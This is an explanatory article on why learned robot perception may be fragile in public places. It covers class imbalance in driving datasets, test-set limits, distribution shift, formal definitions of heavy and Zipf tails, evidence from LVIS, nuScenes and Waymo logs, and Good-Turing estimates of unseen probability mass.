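# Heavy-tailed distributions and the fragility of learned robot perception in public places

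## How a robot learns to recognise what is around it

Robot perception is the branch of robotics concerned with turning sensor readings into a description of which objects are around a robot, where they are and how they move. Most modern robots do this with a perception model, a program that engineers train on recorded data instead of writing its rules by hand. The recordings mostly show ordinary scenes. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, for unusual situations such as animals or furniture on the road. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then removed most of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total.

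A robot in a street, a shop or a home has to cope with that remainder too, and how hard this is depends on the machine. A factory arm is a jointed machine, usually bolted to the floor, that welds, lifts or assembles parts. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, put the stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025. A warehouse vehicle carries shelves or pallets around a building closed to the public. A robotaxi is a car that takes passengers without a driver. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 170 million miles with only riders aboard by the end of 2025, according to Tsui (2026) in *ML at Waymo*. A pavement delivery robot is a small wheeled box that brings meals and parcels along footpaths. A humanoid has arms and legs of roughly human proportions so that it can work in rooms laid out for people. Much of the evidence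 on perception failures comes from robotaxis, because their failures are the best documented.

### From a camera frame to a movement

A robotaxi is driving through a city at 50 km/h when a woman pushing a stroller steps off the kerb. The car's sensors deliver a stream of numbers. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical arrangement, used on the cars that recorded its public dataset in Boston and Singapore: six cameras taking 12 frames a second, five radars, and a spinning lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One camera frame has 1600 by 900 pixels with three colour values each, or about 4.3 million numbers. By the next frame, the robotaxi has moved a little over a metre.

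Current robotaxis combine cameras, lidar and radar because each sensor has its own weakness. Cameras capture colour and texture but measure distance poorly. Lidar locates objects precisely, typically out to 50–150 metres, but reveals less about what they are. Radar reaches 200–300 metres and measures speed directly, but gives only coarse positions. Waymo (2026) describes lidar and radar as the backup when a camera's view is limited.

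The perception model turns the numbers into objects. Detection marks an object's position with a box. Classification gives the object a label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian", and a score. Tracking links the box to boxes in earlier frames, so that the woman stays one object with a path and a speed. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical sequence that follows. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path for the car, and a control layer converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Meanwhile, another layer compares the sensor data with a map to locate the car.

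Perception errors affect the modules that come after. If the model labels the stroller as a traffic cone, the prediction module will forecast that it stays put, and even a planner that works correctly may steer too close. If the model draws no box around the stroller, the planner will not account for it. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the interfaces between these modules brittle, partly because engineers often tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning.

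An end-to-end network replaces the chain with a single trained system that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. Nobody has to decide in advance what a description of a pedestrian should contain. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov argued for learned descriptions in an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, saying that one cannot simply list a sufficient set of variables for driving. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, used one network from cameras to controls and eliminated thousands of lines of hand-written code.

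The label "end-to-end" covers many designs, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that most of them keep distinct internal parts but train them together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such design. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data. Another, a model trained on images and text, contributes general knowledge about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Waymo trains the whole system jointly, but it still outputs explicit representations of objects, and a separate onboard layer checks the paths that the network proposes.

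Nebot and Berrio Perez think early operational evidence suggests that the newer end-to-end design copes better with rare situations. They also explain that the first stage of training, in which the network copies human drivers, leaves a gap because the recordings contain few or no examples of unusual situations, and people react to them inconsistently. A further stage rewards the network for safe behaviour in collected and simulated edge cases, though poor simulation or a badly chosen reward can limit what it achieves. The end-to-end network therefore still depends on examples, although it learns from a driver's steering instead of labelled boxes.

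### Training on an average

Training a perception model starts from labelled examples: camera frames or lidar scans in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. A loss function converts each of the model's answers into a number that grows with the error. For classification a common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 95% then costs 0.05 and a probability of 1% costs 4.6. What training reduces is the average over all n examples:

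average loss = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) / n

The model itself is a neural network, a large stack of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent checks, for each parameter, which way the loss would move after a small nudge, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains it, and then shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

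new parameters = old parameters − λ × gradient of the average loss

The learning rate, λ, sets the size of the step. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient for all parameters at once, which *The New Associationism* (2026) describes as efficient even in very large networks. The method is not specific to robots. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe the same steps for telling electrons from protons in a particle detector.

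Rare classes have little effect on the average loss because the sum of losses is divided by n, the total number of examples. Suppose the data hold 9,999 examples of cars and one of an ambulance. This is close to the ratio in nuScenes, where Caesar and colleagues counted roughly 10,000 annotations of cars, the most common class, for each annotation of an ambulance, the least common. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 95% for every car and 1% for the ambulance, the cars add 513 to the sum of losses and the ambulance adds 4.6. Recognising the ambulance perfectly would lower the average loss from 0.0517 to 0.0513, a reduction of less than 1%. Raising the probability for cars from 95% to 96% instead would lower it to 0.0413, a reduction more than twenty times as large. A program that always answered "car" would be right in 99.99% of cases.

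*Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains that minimising average error gives majority groups more influence, so the trained network does well on average but worse on minority groups. A large enough network may avoid this by fitting both the cars and the ambulance. Engineers can also show the network rare kinds of object more often than they occur, as all the top entries in the 2019 nuScenes detection contest did, but they need some examples to repeat.

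The frequency of each label in the training data also affects how a classifier decides doubtful cases. A classifier trained in the usual way approximates the probability of each label given the input, and Duarte and colleagues show that this probability depends partly on those frequencies. Suppose a distant, half-hidden shape is 100 times as likely to appear when the object is an ambulance as when it is a car. If the training data has one ambulance for every 9,999 cars, the probability of "ambulance" is 100 / (100 + 9,999), or about 1%. That figure is correct if the street has the same mix as the data. But it does not reflect how much harm each mistake would do, and missing an ambulance may do far more harm than mistaking a car for one. Standard loss functions do not include this difference unless an engineer adds it.

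### What a test set measures

Engineers judge a trained model on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. A much higher loss on the test set than on the training data indicates overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. A good test score is evidence only that the model does well on new examples from the same source. If both sets come from one collection, anything the collectors never recorded is missing from both, so the score does not measure how the model handles it. The test set can also miss rare kinds of example that the collection does contain. If a kind makes up one in 10,000 examples, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of including none of that kind.

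nuScenes shows how this happens in practice, and its makers were trying to avoid it. They picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each for their interest, looking out for animals, ambulances and jaywalkers. Several of the 23 classes still ended up with very few annotations. For the detection test Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, and so animals, debris, ambulances, police vehicles, strollers and wheelchairs all went. A detector could get a perfect score on this test without ever finding a stroller.

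An overall score can also hide poor performance in conditions that the data include. Night scenes made up 11.6% of the annotated nuScenes frames. On those scenes, a lidar-based model's detection score was 36% lower than on the full validation set, and the scores of two camera-based models were 55% and 58% lower. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since night scenes contain few objects and are harder to annotate. These detectors date from 2019 and newer ones do better, but a weakness confined to about a ninth of the frames will still have little effect on the overall score.

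Overlap between training and test data can inflate a score further. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined models that draw a map of lanes and crossings from live sensor data. More than 80% of the nuScenes validation and test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample, so a model could do well by recalling the place. Some methods lost more than 45 points on a 100-point accuracy scale when the training and test areas were kept apart. Mapping is a severe case because knowing the location is nearly enough to produce the map. The original split by time is fair for moving objects. Later work such as *D2HDMap* (2026) uses geographically separate splits.

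*Dive into Deep Learning* describes an unnamed company whose engineers trained a roadside detector on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine. It failed badly in a real car because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

### When use differs from training

The training distribution is the mix of situations in the training data, including how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the one the robot meets in use. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Another example is a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more people on foot. If the half-hidden shape appears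 outside a hospital, where perhaps one vehicle in 100 is an ambulance, the correct probability that it is an ambulance is 100 / (100 + 99), or about 50%. A model that still uses the old frequencies gives 1%.

A rare case is a situation that belongs to the robot's working environment but seldom or never appears in its training data. Sinha and colleagues note that a model may fail on such inputs even when training and use have exactly the same distribution. This can happen because a finite sample contains too few of them.

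Developers can narrow the range of situations a robot meets by restricting where and when it works. The conditions they designed it for are called its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists limits of geography, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, in rain but not in snow. The place where a company deploys the vehicle may include conditions outside this domain, and BSI (2023) calls that place the target operational domain.

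Snow is easier to rule out with such limits than a mattress on a mapped street in fine weather. The mattress is inside the domain but may be absent from the data. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) argues that developers cannot anticipate every rare case within a domain because the domain is too complex and open.

### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that learned perception is fragile in public places runs as follows.

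1. Public places produce many rare cases. Each is improbable, but their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare outcomes together keep substantial weight.
2. Perception models learn these cases badly.
3. A model's output seldom reveals that the input was unfamiliar.
4. Testing and repair do not remove the problem, because other rare cases remain after engineers have fixed the known ones.
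5. Fallbacks, such as stopping, pulling over or asking a person, do not fully cover the failures that are left.

The conclusion is that a robot with learned perception carries a risk in public places that good average performance does not rule out.

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) takes a strong version of this view, tracing the whole safety problem of driverless cars to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous number of ways a traffic scene can vary. The paper also described driverless cars as much less safe than human drivers. That comparison is now out of date, since Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. A low crash rate is compatible with all five premises, but it limits how large the remaining risk can be where those cars drive.

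Premise 2 also needs care because, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* observes, not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up during development. A car in an unusual shade of green is rare and probably harmless. Some failures have little to do with rarity, such as missing a pedestrian almost entirely hidden behind a van.

The premises also depend on one another. If models reliably flagged unfamiliar inputs, a robot could slow down or call for help in time, and poor recognition would mostly cause delays. If stopping were always safe, a robot would need only a reliable warning that its model's output was uncertain, so that it could stop. Premise 1 matters most, because a model's weakness on rare cases would have little practical effect if those cases together hardly ever occurred.

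## What a heavy tail is, and whether public places have one

The first premise is both that public places produce many rare cases and that the distribution of those cases has a heavy tail. "Heavy tail" has an exact meaning in probability theory, but engineers who write about driverless cars often use it more loosely for the many odd situations a car may meet. The difference matters because the exact definition does not quite fit the argument.

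### Two distributions with the same average

Let X be a quantity that varies by chance, such as the cost of a robot's next accident. P(X > x) is the probability that it exceeds some level x, and the tail is the way this probability shrinks as x becomes large. Adam Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, gives the standard definition. X is heavy-tailed if, for every number s above 0,

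exp(sx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

The first factor grows exponentially, though a small s makes it grow slowly at first. The product can grow without bound for every s only if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

The exponential distribution fails this test. If its average is 1, then P(X > x) = exp(−x), and for s = 0.1 the product is exp(−0.9x), which falls towards zero. The Pareto distribution, also known as a power law, passes. Its tail is

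P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α

where x_min is the smallest possible value and α controls how fast the tail falls. With x_min = 0.5 and α = 2 the average is again 1, and P(X > x) = 0.25 / x². For s = 0.1 the product at first falls too, to about 0.005 at x = 20. But it is back up to 0.55 at x = 100, passes 3,000 at x = 200 and never stops growing.

| Level x (average is 1) | Exponential: chance of exceeding x | Pareto with α = 2: chance of exceeding x |
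|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 25% |
| 5 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 1,600 |
| 50 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 1 in 10,000 |

The two chances never differ by much more than a factor of two at levels between one and five times the average, but at twenty times the average they differ by a factor of 300,000.

Doubling x divides this Pareto tail by four, whatever the starting value. Only Pareto distributions have such a fixed ratio at every scale, but other distributions can also be heavy-tailed. Nóbrega and Rodegheri found in *Distribution of Traffic Penalties in Rio de Janeiro* that the distribution of drivers' penalty points did not follow a power law but still fell off more slowly than an exponential.

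### A tail of kinds and a tail of harm

The cost of an accident is an amount, but situations in a street are not. A mattress on the road is neither more nor less than a loose dog. To speak of a tail here, one lists the kinds of situation from the most common to the least and works with each kind's rank, i. In a Zipf distribution the probability of the i-th kind is

p_i = C / i^β

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1 the tenth kind is a tenth as common as the first, and with β = 2 it is a hundredth as common. Suppose there are a million kinds. Those ranked below the thousandth then have 48% of the total probability if β = 1, but only 0.06% if β = 2.

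Ohannessian and Dahleh (2012), in *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails*, define a heavy tail without using ranks. They count the kinds whose probability is at least x and ask how the count grows as x approaches zero. The tail is heavy if the count grows like x^(−α), for some α between 0 and 1, apart from a slowly changing factor. For a Zipf distribution with β above 1, α is 1/β, so with β = 2, lowering x by a factor of 100 multiplies the count by ten. A geometric distribution, where each kind is, say, half as common as the one before, has a light tail because the same step adds only six or seven kinds, however many the count already includes.

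"Long tail" in this sense means that many different rare situations together have substantial probability. A heavy tail of harm, by contrast, means that a few events cause much of the total damage. Wierman explains the second idea with a class of 50 students. If their total height is surprisingly large, many of them are probably a little tall, but if they have a million Instagram followers between them, one student is probably a celebrity.

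Either tail can occur without the other. A robot that carries plates through a restaurant may meet thousands of odd obstacles and never do anything worse than break crockery. Plane accidents are a single category of event, but their death tolls vary enormously. *Heavy-tailed distributions in fatal traffic accidents* (2009) found that deaths per plane accident roughly followed a power law between 5 and 200 deaths, and that aircraft capacity cut the tail off above that range. The daily number of fatal car accidents in the United States fitted a bell curve. Neither result shows how many kinds of situation lead to crashes, which is what the first premise is about.

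### Rare in the street or missing from the data

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of driverless cars for about 30 years, represents training data as points on a sheet of paper, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. Point A lies between the clusters. It might be a damp road after the rain has stopped, which a model could treat as fully dry or fully wet. Point B lies far outside both clusters and might be a frozen or flooded road, where the model has nothing to extrapolate from. Koopman calls both points out-of-distribution.

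His third example is a record of the results of a million tickets for Powerball, an American lottery in which each ticket has a 1 in 292,201,338 chance of winning the jackpot. The probability that the record includes a jackpot is about 0.3%. Jackpots belong to the distribution that produced the tickets, but they are so rare that the record probably lacks one. Ice was missing from the driving data for a different reason, because the data were collected in warm weather. Buying more tickets would eventually produce a jackpot, but more driving in warm weather would never produce ice. A model trained on these records cannot make use of that difference, because it has no examples of jackpots or ice.

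Distribution shift is a change in the overall mix of situations, not a property of any single input. It can happen even when every object is familiar, as when a car moves to the streets around a hospital and meets more ambulances. A jackpot can occur without any such change.

Snow is harder to classify. Suppose a company records its data in a desert city and then runs its cars in a city with three months of snow. The mix has shifted, and a snowy street is an out-of-distribution input. Snow is also a rare case in the sense defined earlier, because it belongs to the working environment and is absent from the training data, even though it is common in the second city. Koopman's definition of an edge case also covers common things, because it includes anything under-represented in the training data, such as heavy parkas missing from recordings made in summer.

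But snow should not count as evidence for the first premise, because one winter of recording would supply thousands of examples of it. No similar recording campaign exists for a collection of situations that each occur once in many millions of miles. The tail in the premise has to consist of things that are rare in the street itself. Otherwise, the problem would be only that companies had collected data in too few places.

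Three popular terms blur these lines. In general engineering, an "edge case" is a problem at one extreme of a system's operation, and a "corner case" combines two or more extremes. Writers on driverless cars use "edge case" for anything unusual. Koopman goes further and holds that any mistake by a driverless car means, by definition, that it has met an edge case, unless equipment has failed. Under that definition, edge cases always cause failures, so their link with failure is not evidence that models learn rare cases badly. "Black swan", a term popularised by the essayist Nassim Taleb, means an event outside normal expectations that has an enormous effect and looks explainable afterwards. Most rare cases, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, are not black swans, because engineers could have predicted them.

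### Which property the argument needs

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman imagined 100,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, all equally rare. This uniform distribution has no heavy tail, because the probability of any rank above 100,000 is zero and stays zero when multiplied by exp(sx). Yet an engineer would face the same difficulty that the first premise describes. Each kind is so improbable that the data probably lack it, but together the kinds make up all of the danger.

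Strictly speaking, no distribution over a finite number of kinds can be heavy-tailed, because the definition concerns a limit that a finite list never reaches. Some distributions that do satisfy the definition cause little trouble. The table compares five distributions by how much of their total probability belongs to very rare kinds.

| Distribution over kinds | Heavy-tailed by the formal definition? | Share in kinds rarer than 1 in 10,000 | Share in kinds rarer than 1 in a million |
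|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 100,000 kinds | No | 100% | 0% |
| Zipf with β = 1, a million kinds | No | 51% | 19% |
| Zipf with β = 2, no limit on kinds | Yes | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Zipf with β = 3, no limit on kinds | Yes | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Geometric, each kind half as common as the last | No | 0.01% | 0.0002% |

Neither of the two worst cases in the table meets the formal definition of a heavy tail. A term from the statistics of vocabulary, "large number of rare events", better describes what they have in common. In *zipfR*, Evert and Baroni describe this as a very large number of types, with a substantial part of the probability spread over very infrequent ones. Most words occur once or not at all in a given text collection.

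Whether a problem has this property depends on the amount of data as well as on the distribution. *Word Frequency Distributions*, Geoffrey Sampson's review of Harald Baayen's book of the same name, repeats Baayen's example of a fair die. After five throws, an average of about two and a half of the six faces will have come up exactly once. After 40 throws, almost none will, because nearly every face will have come up several times. Five throws are too few even for six equally likely outcomes. For vocabulary, a sample of tens of millions of words is still comparable to the first few throws.

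So the argument depends on the total probability of the situations a robot will meet that are too rare to appear more than a few times in any data its makers can collect. This total must be large enough to matter for safety, and how large that is depends on the harm a failure would do. It can be large enough when the distribution has a heavy tail with a small β, or when it is uniform over very many kinds of situation.

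The shape of the distribution still affects how much more data would help. If developers could collect enough data to cover every kind more common than one in a million, they would cover every kind in the uniform case. Under the Zipf distribution with β = 1, this hundredfold increase in coverage would reduce the probability left in uncovered kinds from 51% to 19%.

### What images and driving logs show

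Good evidence shows that public scenes contain many rare kinds of thing, and that these add up, but the evidence for any particular shape of the tail is much weaker. A slide in Koopman's 2018 talk was titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote that a heavy tail of surprises "could" defeat a method of driving until the vehicle fails and then fixing the fault. In a later essay he was more confident, calling a heavy tail "expected". But he cited his 2018 paper for the claim that rare events add up to a risk too large to ignore, and he gave no measured distribution.

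The clearest counts come from photographs. *LVIS* (2019) introduced a collection of images in which people outlined objects from more than 1,000 everyday categories, searching each image repeatedly and without automatic labelling. The paper describes the categories as Zipf-distributed and reports that labelling more images just turns up more rare categories. *MosaicFusion* (2023) gives figures for a later version with 100,000 training images and 1,203 categories. Of these, 337 appear in ten images or fewer, 461 in 11 to 100, and 405 in more than 100.

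More than a quarter of the categories are therefore very rare, but together they make up a small share of all appearances. Even if all 337 appeared in ten images each, and every other category in as few as its group allows, the rare group would account for only 7% of appearances. The true share must be far lower, because some categories appear in thousands of images. A large number of rare categories thus doesn't imply a high probability of encountering one. LVIS also covers only its chosen vocabulary, so the count leaves out anything beyond it.

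Driving datasets have fewer classes, so they provide less evidence about the tail. A steep drop in frequency from common to rare classes is, if anything, evidence against a long tail, although people often cite ratios such as the 10,000 to one between cars and ambulances in nuScenes as signs of one. If the 23 nuScenes classes followed a Zipf distribution exactly, a ratio of 10,000 would mean a β of about 2.9, and all kinds beyond the 23rd would together have about 0.1% of the probability. Two end points don't determine the curve between them, so this calculation is only a reason to distrust the ratio and can't be used to estimate the tail.

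The ratio also depends on how finely the labels divide objects. It was 36 in KITTI, an older driving dataset, and Caesar and colleagues attribute the much greater imbalance in nuScenes to its finer classes. Dividing "animal" into species would lengthen the tail even if the objects stayed the same. For safety, objects should count as one kind if the robot handles them in the same way. A sofa and a mattress are one kind for a car that steers around any bulky object. The most serious difficulty with measuring the tail is that it depends on the model as well as the street, because a model that generalises better faces fewer kinds of object.

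Actions, like objects, are unevenly distributed. *Driving into the Future* (2023) reports that a large proportion of nuScenes frames show steering angles under 30 degrees at 10–20 metres per second. To train their model on rarer manoeuvres, the researchers sorted 1,048 clips into a grid of 352 combinations of angle and speed and sampled equally from each combination. Some combinations, such as a sharp turn at motorway speed, are rare because drivers avoid them, so an empty cell in such a grid does not always mean that data is missing.

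### Recent collections of unusual driving

Researchers now select unusual scenes for some newer datasets. Xu and colleagues kept 0.03% of the driving in Waymo's logs, or about one mile in 3,000. At that rate, Waymo's 170 million miles with only riders aboard would include about 50,000 miles of unusual driving. This is strong evidence against the idea that rare cases, taken together, hardly ever occur. The true share could be higher, since the automatic filter could find only what its rules covered.

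Xu and colleagues sorted the scenes into 11 clusters, the largest of which were intersections, debris and pedestrians. The clusters don't show how many kinds of object there were, since a cluster such as debris might contain five kinds or five thousand. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, score the scenes for rarity from 0 to 100, and the top tenth averaged around 93. These scores rate how unusual a scene looks, and nobody counted how often such scenes occur.

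Other collections use "long-tail" differently. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20,000 clips from the logs of Motional, a developer of driverless cars. An unusual object qualified a clip only if it made the car brake, yield, stop or change lanes. A language model proposed clips and human experts confirmed 82% of them, whereas Waymo's reviewers had kept only 30% of what their filter proposed. The selection rules differed, so the two rates are not a fair comparison, but they show how much any share of "long-tail" driving depends on who defines the term.

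In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) apply the term to roadworks. They reconstructed 4,244 scenes in 17 American cities from ordinary dashcam videos, because the instrumented fleets that supply most driving data cover only a few cities. Roadworks are more like the snow example than the lottery jackpot, because they are a familiar sight that the usual datasets cover poorly. Further training on the new scenes cut a planning model's sideways error by 65%. However, the layouts of cones, signs and closed lanes vary a great deal, and some may themselves be rare.

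### Attempts to fit a curve

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, did fit a distribution to surprises on the road. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration, and the likely spread around that prediction, from recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles in America, Europe and China. Then they divided each prediction error by the predicted spread and fitted this tail to the results:

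P(|error| > σ) = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k), with a above 0 and k below 0

The fit was close, with an average R² of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A bell curve underestimated the frequency of errors beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000.

That factor does not establish a heavy tail, because a bell curve's tail is far thinner than even an exponential's. The fitted formula is itself close to an exponential when k is near zero. At one American intersection k was −0.015, which makes the curve almost exponential over the range that matters, while for the driving dataset Argoverse 2 it was −0.81, a very heavy tail. The factor is also suspiciously large. It would put about 4% of errors beyond five standard deviations, which is the most any distribution can have there, so the network probably predicted too small a spread. In any case, the tail describes only sizes, so it does not distinguish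 a driver braking for a mattress from one braking equally hard for a dog.

Disengagement reports also have limits, though they would seem a better source. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report each time the system gives up control or the test driver takes over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used reports from December 2017 to November 2019, when Waymo and Cruise had about 0.1 such events per thousand miles and Zoox about 0.6. Its statistical models describe when events happen but not what kind they are. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the lowest rate of any company fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. It also warns that companies report differently, that the reports contain only basic information about each event, and that rates may fall simply because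 test drivers come to trust the car.

*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* sorts the causes of disengagements into six classes, one of which is "perception discrepancy". That class could include both a mattress that a car overlooked and a flock of birds that it mistook for a solid obstacle. A direct test for a heavy tail would need a specific description of every surprise and a plot of the number of different descriptions against miles driven. If the tail were heavy in Ohannessian and Dahleh's sense, that number would keep growing as a power of the mileage. If there were 100,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, it would eventually level off, though perhaps only after more miles than any fleet has driven.

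## How many unseen cases remain after long testing

Nobody has yet plotted the number of different surprises against miles driven, so the shape of the tail in public places is unknown. Statisticians can still calculate the unseen mass for an assumed shape, or estimate it from a log of past surprises without knowing the exact shape. The unseen mass is the total probability of all kinds of situation that have not yet appeared in the data. If it is 5%, about one in twenty of the next situations will be of a kind the developers have never recorded.

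### The expected unseen mass

Suppose a kind of situation has probability p. One observation misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent observations all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If they all miss it, the kind adds p to the unseen mass, and otherwise it adds nothing. On average it therefore adds p(1 − p)^n, and the sum over all kinds gives

expected unseen mass = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^n

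Common kinds add almost nothing to the unseen mass, because the log almost certainly contains them. A very rare kind is probably missing from the log, but it adds little because its probability is so small. A single kind adds the most, about 0.37/n, when its probability p is close to 1/n. So the unseen mass can be large only if a great many kinds have probabilities around 1/n or below.

| Distribution over kinds | Unseen mass after 10,000 observations | After 1,000,000 observations |
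|---|---|---|
| Geometric, each kind half as common as the last | 0.014% | 0.00014% |
| Zipf with β = 2 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Zipf with β = 1.25 | 17% | 7% |
| Uniform, 100,000 kinds | 90% | 0.005% |

A hundred times as much data divides the unseen mass by 100 in the geometric case, by 10 in the Zipf case with β = 2, and by only 2.5 in the Zipf case with β = 1.25. In the uniform case, the unseen mass stays high until the number of observations passes the number of kinds, then falls rapidly.

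The rate for a Zipf distribution with β above 1 follows from two steps. The kinds rarer than 1 in n are those beyond a rank of roughly n^(1/β). The total probability of everything beyond rank r shrinks like r^(−(β − 1)). Putting the first expression into the second gives

unseen mass ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/β))

In *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017) give the same rate, apart from a slowly changing factor, for every tail that is heavy in Ohannessian and Dahleh's sense. They credit the underlying theorem to Karlin. At that rate, halving the unseen mass takes 4 times as much data if β = 2, 32 times as much if β = 1.25, and 2,048 times as much if β = 1.1.

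All of these figures assume independent observations from a fixed distribution. Ben-Hamou and colleagues admit that independence may seem unrealistic for words, since each word in a sentence depends on those before it. Consecutive camera frames depend on each other even more, because they show nearly the same scene. For a robot, an observation should therefore be a separate encounter rather than a frame.

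### Estimating the unseen mass from a log

A developer does not know β, but the log itself contains a clue. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to Good and Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Good published it in 1953 and gave Turing most of the credit for the idea. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the formula, but Good later forgot the details. The Good-Turing estimate is

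estimated unseen mass = (number of kinds that appear exactly once) / n

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, offer one explanation of why the formula above works. If one observation is removed from the log, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when that kind appears only once in the full log. Repeating this for every observation gives the share that would have been new, which is what the formula calculates. The estimate is slightly too high on average because it describes a log with one fewer observation, but Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the excess is below 1/n.

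A hypothetical robotaxi company has logged 1,000 surprises and sorted them into 375 kinds. Of these kinds, 300 appear once, 30 twice, 12 three times, 7 four times and 26 more often. Dividing the 300 kinds that appear once by the 1,000 surprises gives an estimate that about 30% of the next surprises will be of a new kind. Ben-Hamou and colleagues also give a formula for the variance of the error, which here implies a typical error of √(300 + 2 × 30) / 1,000, or 1.9 percentage points. The true share is probably between 26% and 34%.

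The same counts can predict how many new kinds further driving will reveal. If the company collects t times as many surprises again, the Good-Toulmin estimate of the number of new kinds is

t × 300 − t² × 30 + t³ × 12 − t⁴ × 7 + …

For another 1,000 surprises, t is 1 and the sum comes to about 280. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes this estimate as reliable until the sample doubles but potentially unstable beyond that. In the invented log, the first four terms at t = 10 are 3,000, −3,000, 12,000 and −70,000, so small chance variations in the counts overwhelm the estimate.

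A longer forecast needs an assumption about the tail. For heavy tails, Ben-Hamou and colleagues prove that the share of kinds that appear only once converges to 1/β. Here that share is 300/375, or 0.8, so β = 1.25. If the tail kept that shape, the company would need 32,000 surprises to bring the 30% down to 15%.

The log has to include encounters that the car now handles well. If it lists only failures, and engineers repair each one successfully, no kind of failure happens twice. Every kind in the log then appears once, and the estimate is 100% no matter how little danger remains.

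The estimate depends on what counts as a kind, as does the length of the tail. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied this with wearable motion sensors in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They measured the total probability of kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples, which is the unseen mass when that number is one. Their data included 1,533 five-second recordings of two people. Treating each activity as a kind gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. Kinds with few examples held a larger share of the probability under the finer divisions, although the recordings were the same.

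Pal and colleagues divided another set of recordings still more finely and assigned about 95% of the probability to kinds with fewer than five examples. They got 95% again from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and took the agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning. That inference is weak, because any dataset will approach 100% if someone divides it finely enough. Their curves also use observed frequencies as probabilities, which gives every unobserved kind a probability of zero, so the curves are not Good-Turing estimates.

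### Why no estimate works for every distribution

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator of the unseen mass works for every distribution when judged by relative error, the error as a fraction of the true value. Absolute error is too weak a test because the unseen mass shrinks towards zero as data accumulates, so a program that always answered "zero" would eventually have a tiny absolute error. That would still be a bad answer if the true value were one in a million and the unseen situations were deadly.

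The proof starts from the same geometric distribution as in the table. Mossel and Ohannessian split every kind after the first into a pair, one member with a quarter of its probability and the other with three quarters. A log may then contain every kind up to the first member of some pair and none after it. If that member is the smaller one, the unseen mass is 7/5 of what it would be if that member were the larger one. The same log can arise in both cases, so an estimator that uses only the log must give the same answer for both. Such logs occur with probability at least 2 in 10,000 at each of an endless series of sample sizes, each double the last. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) later gave a simpler proof.

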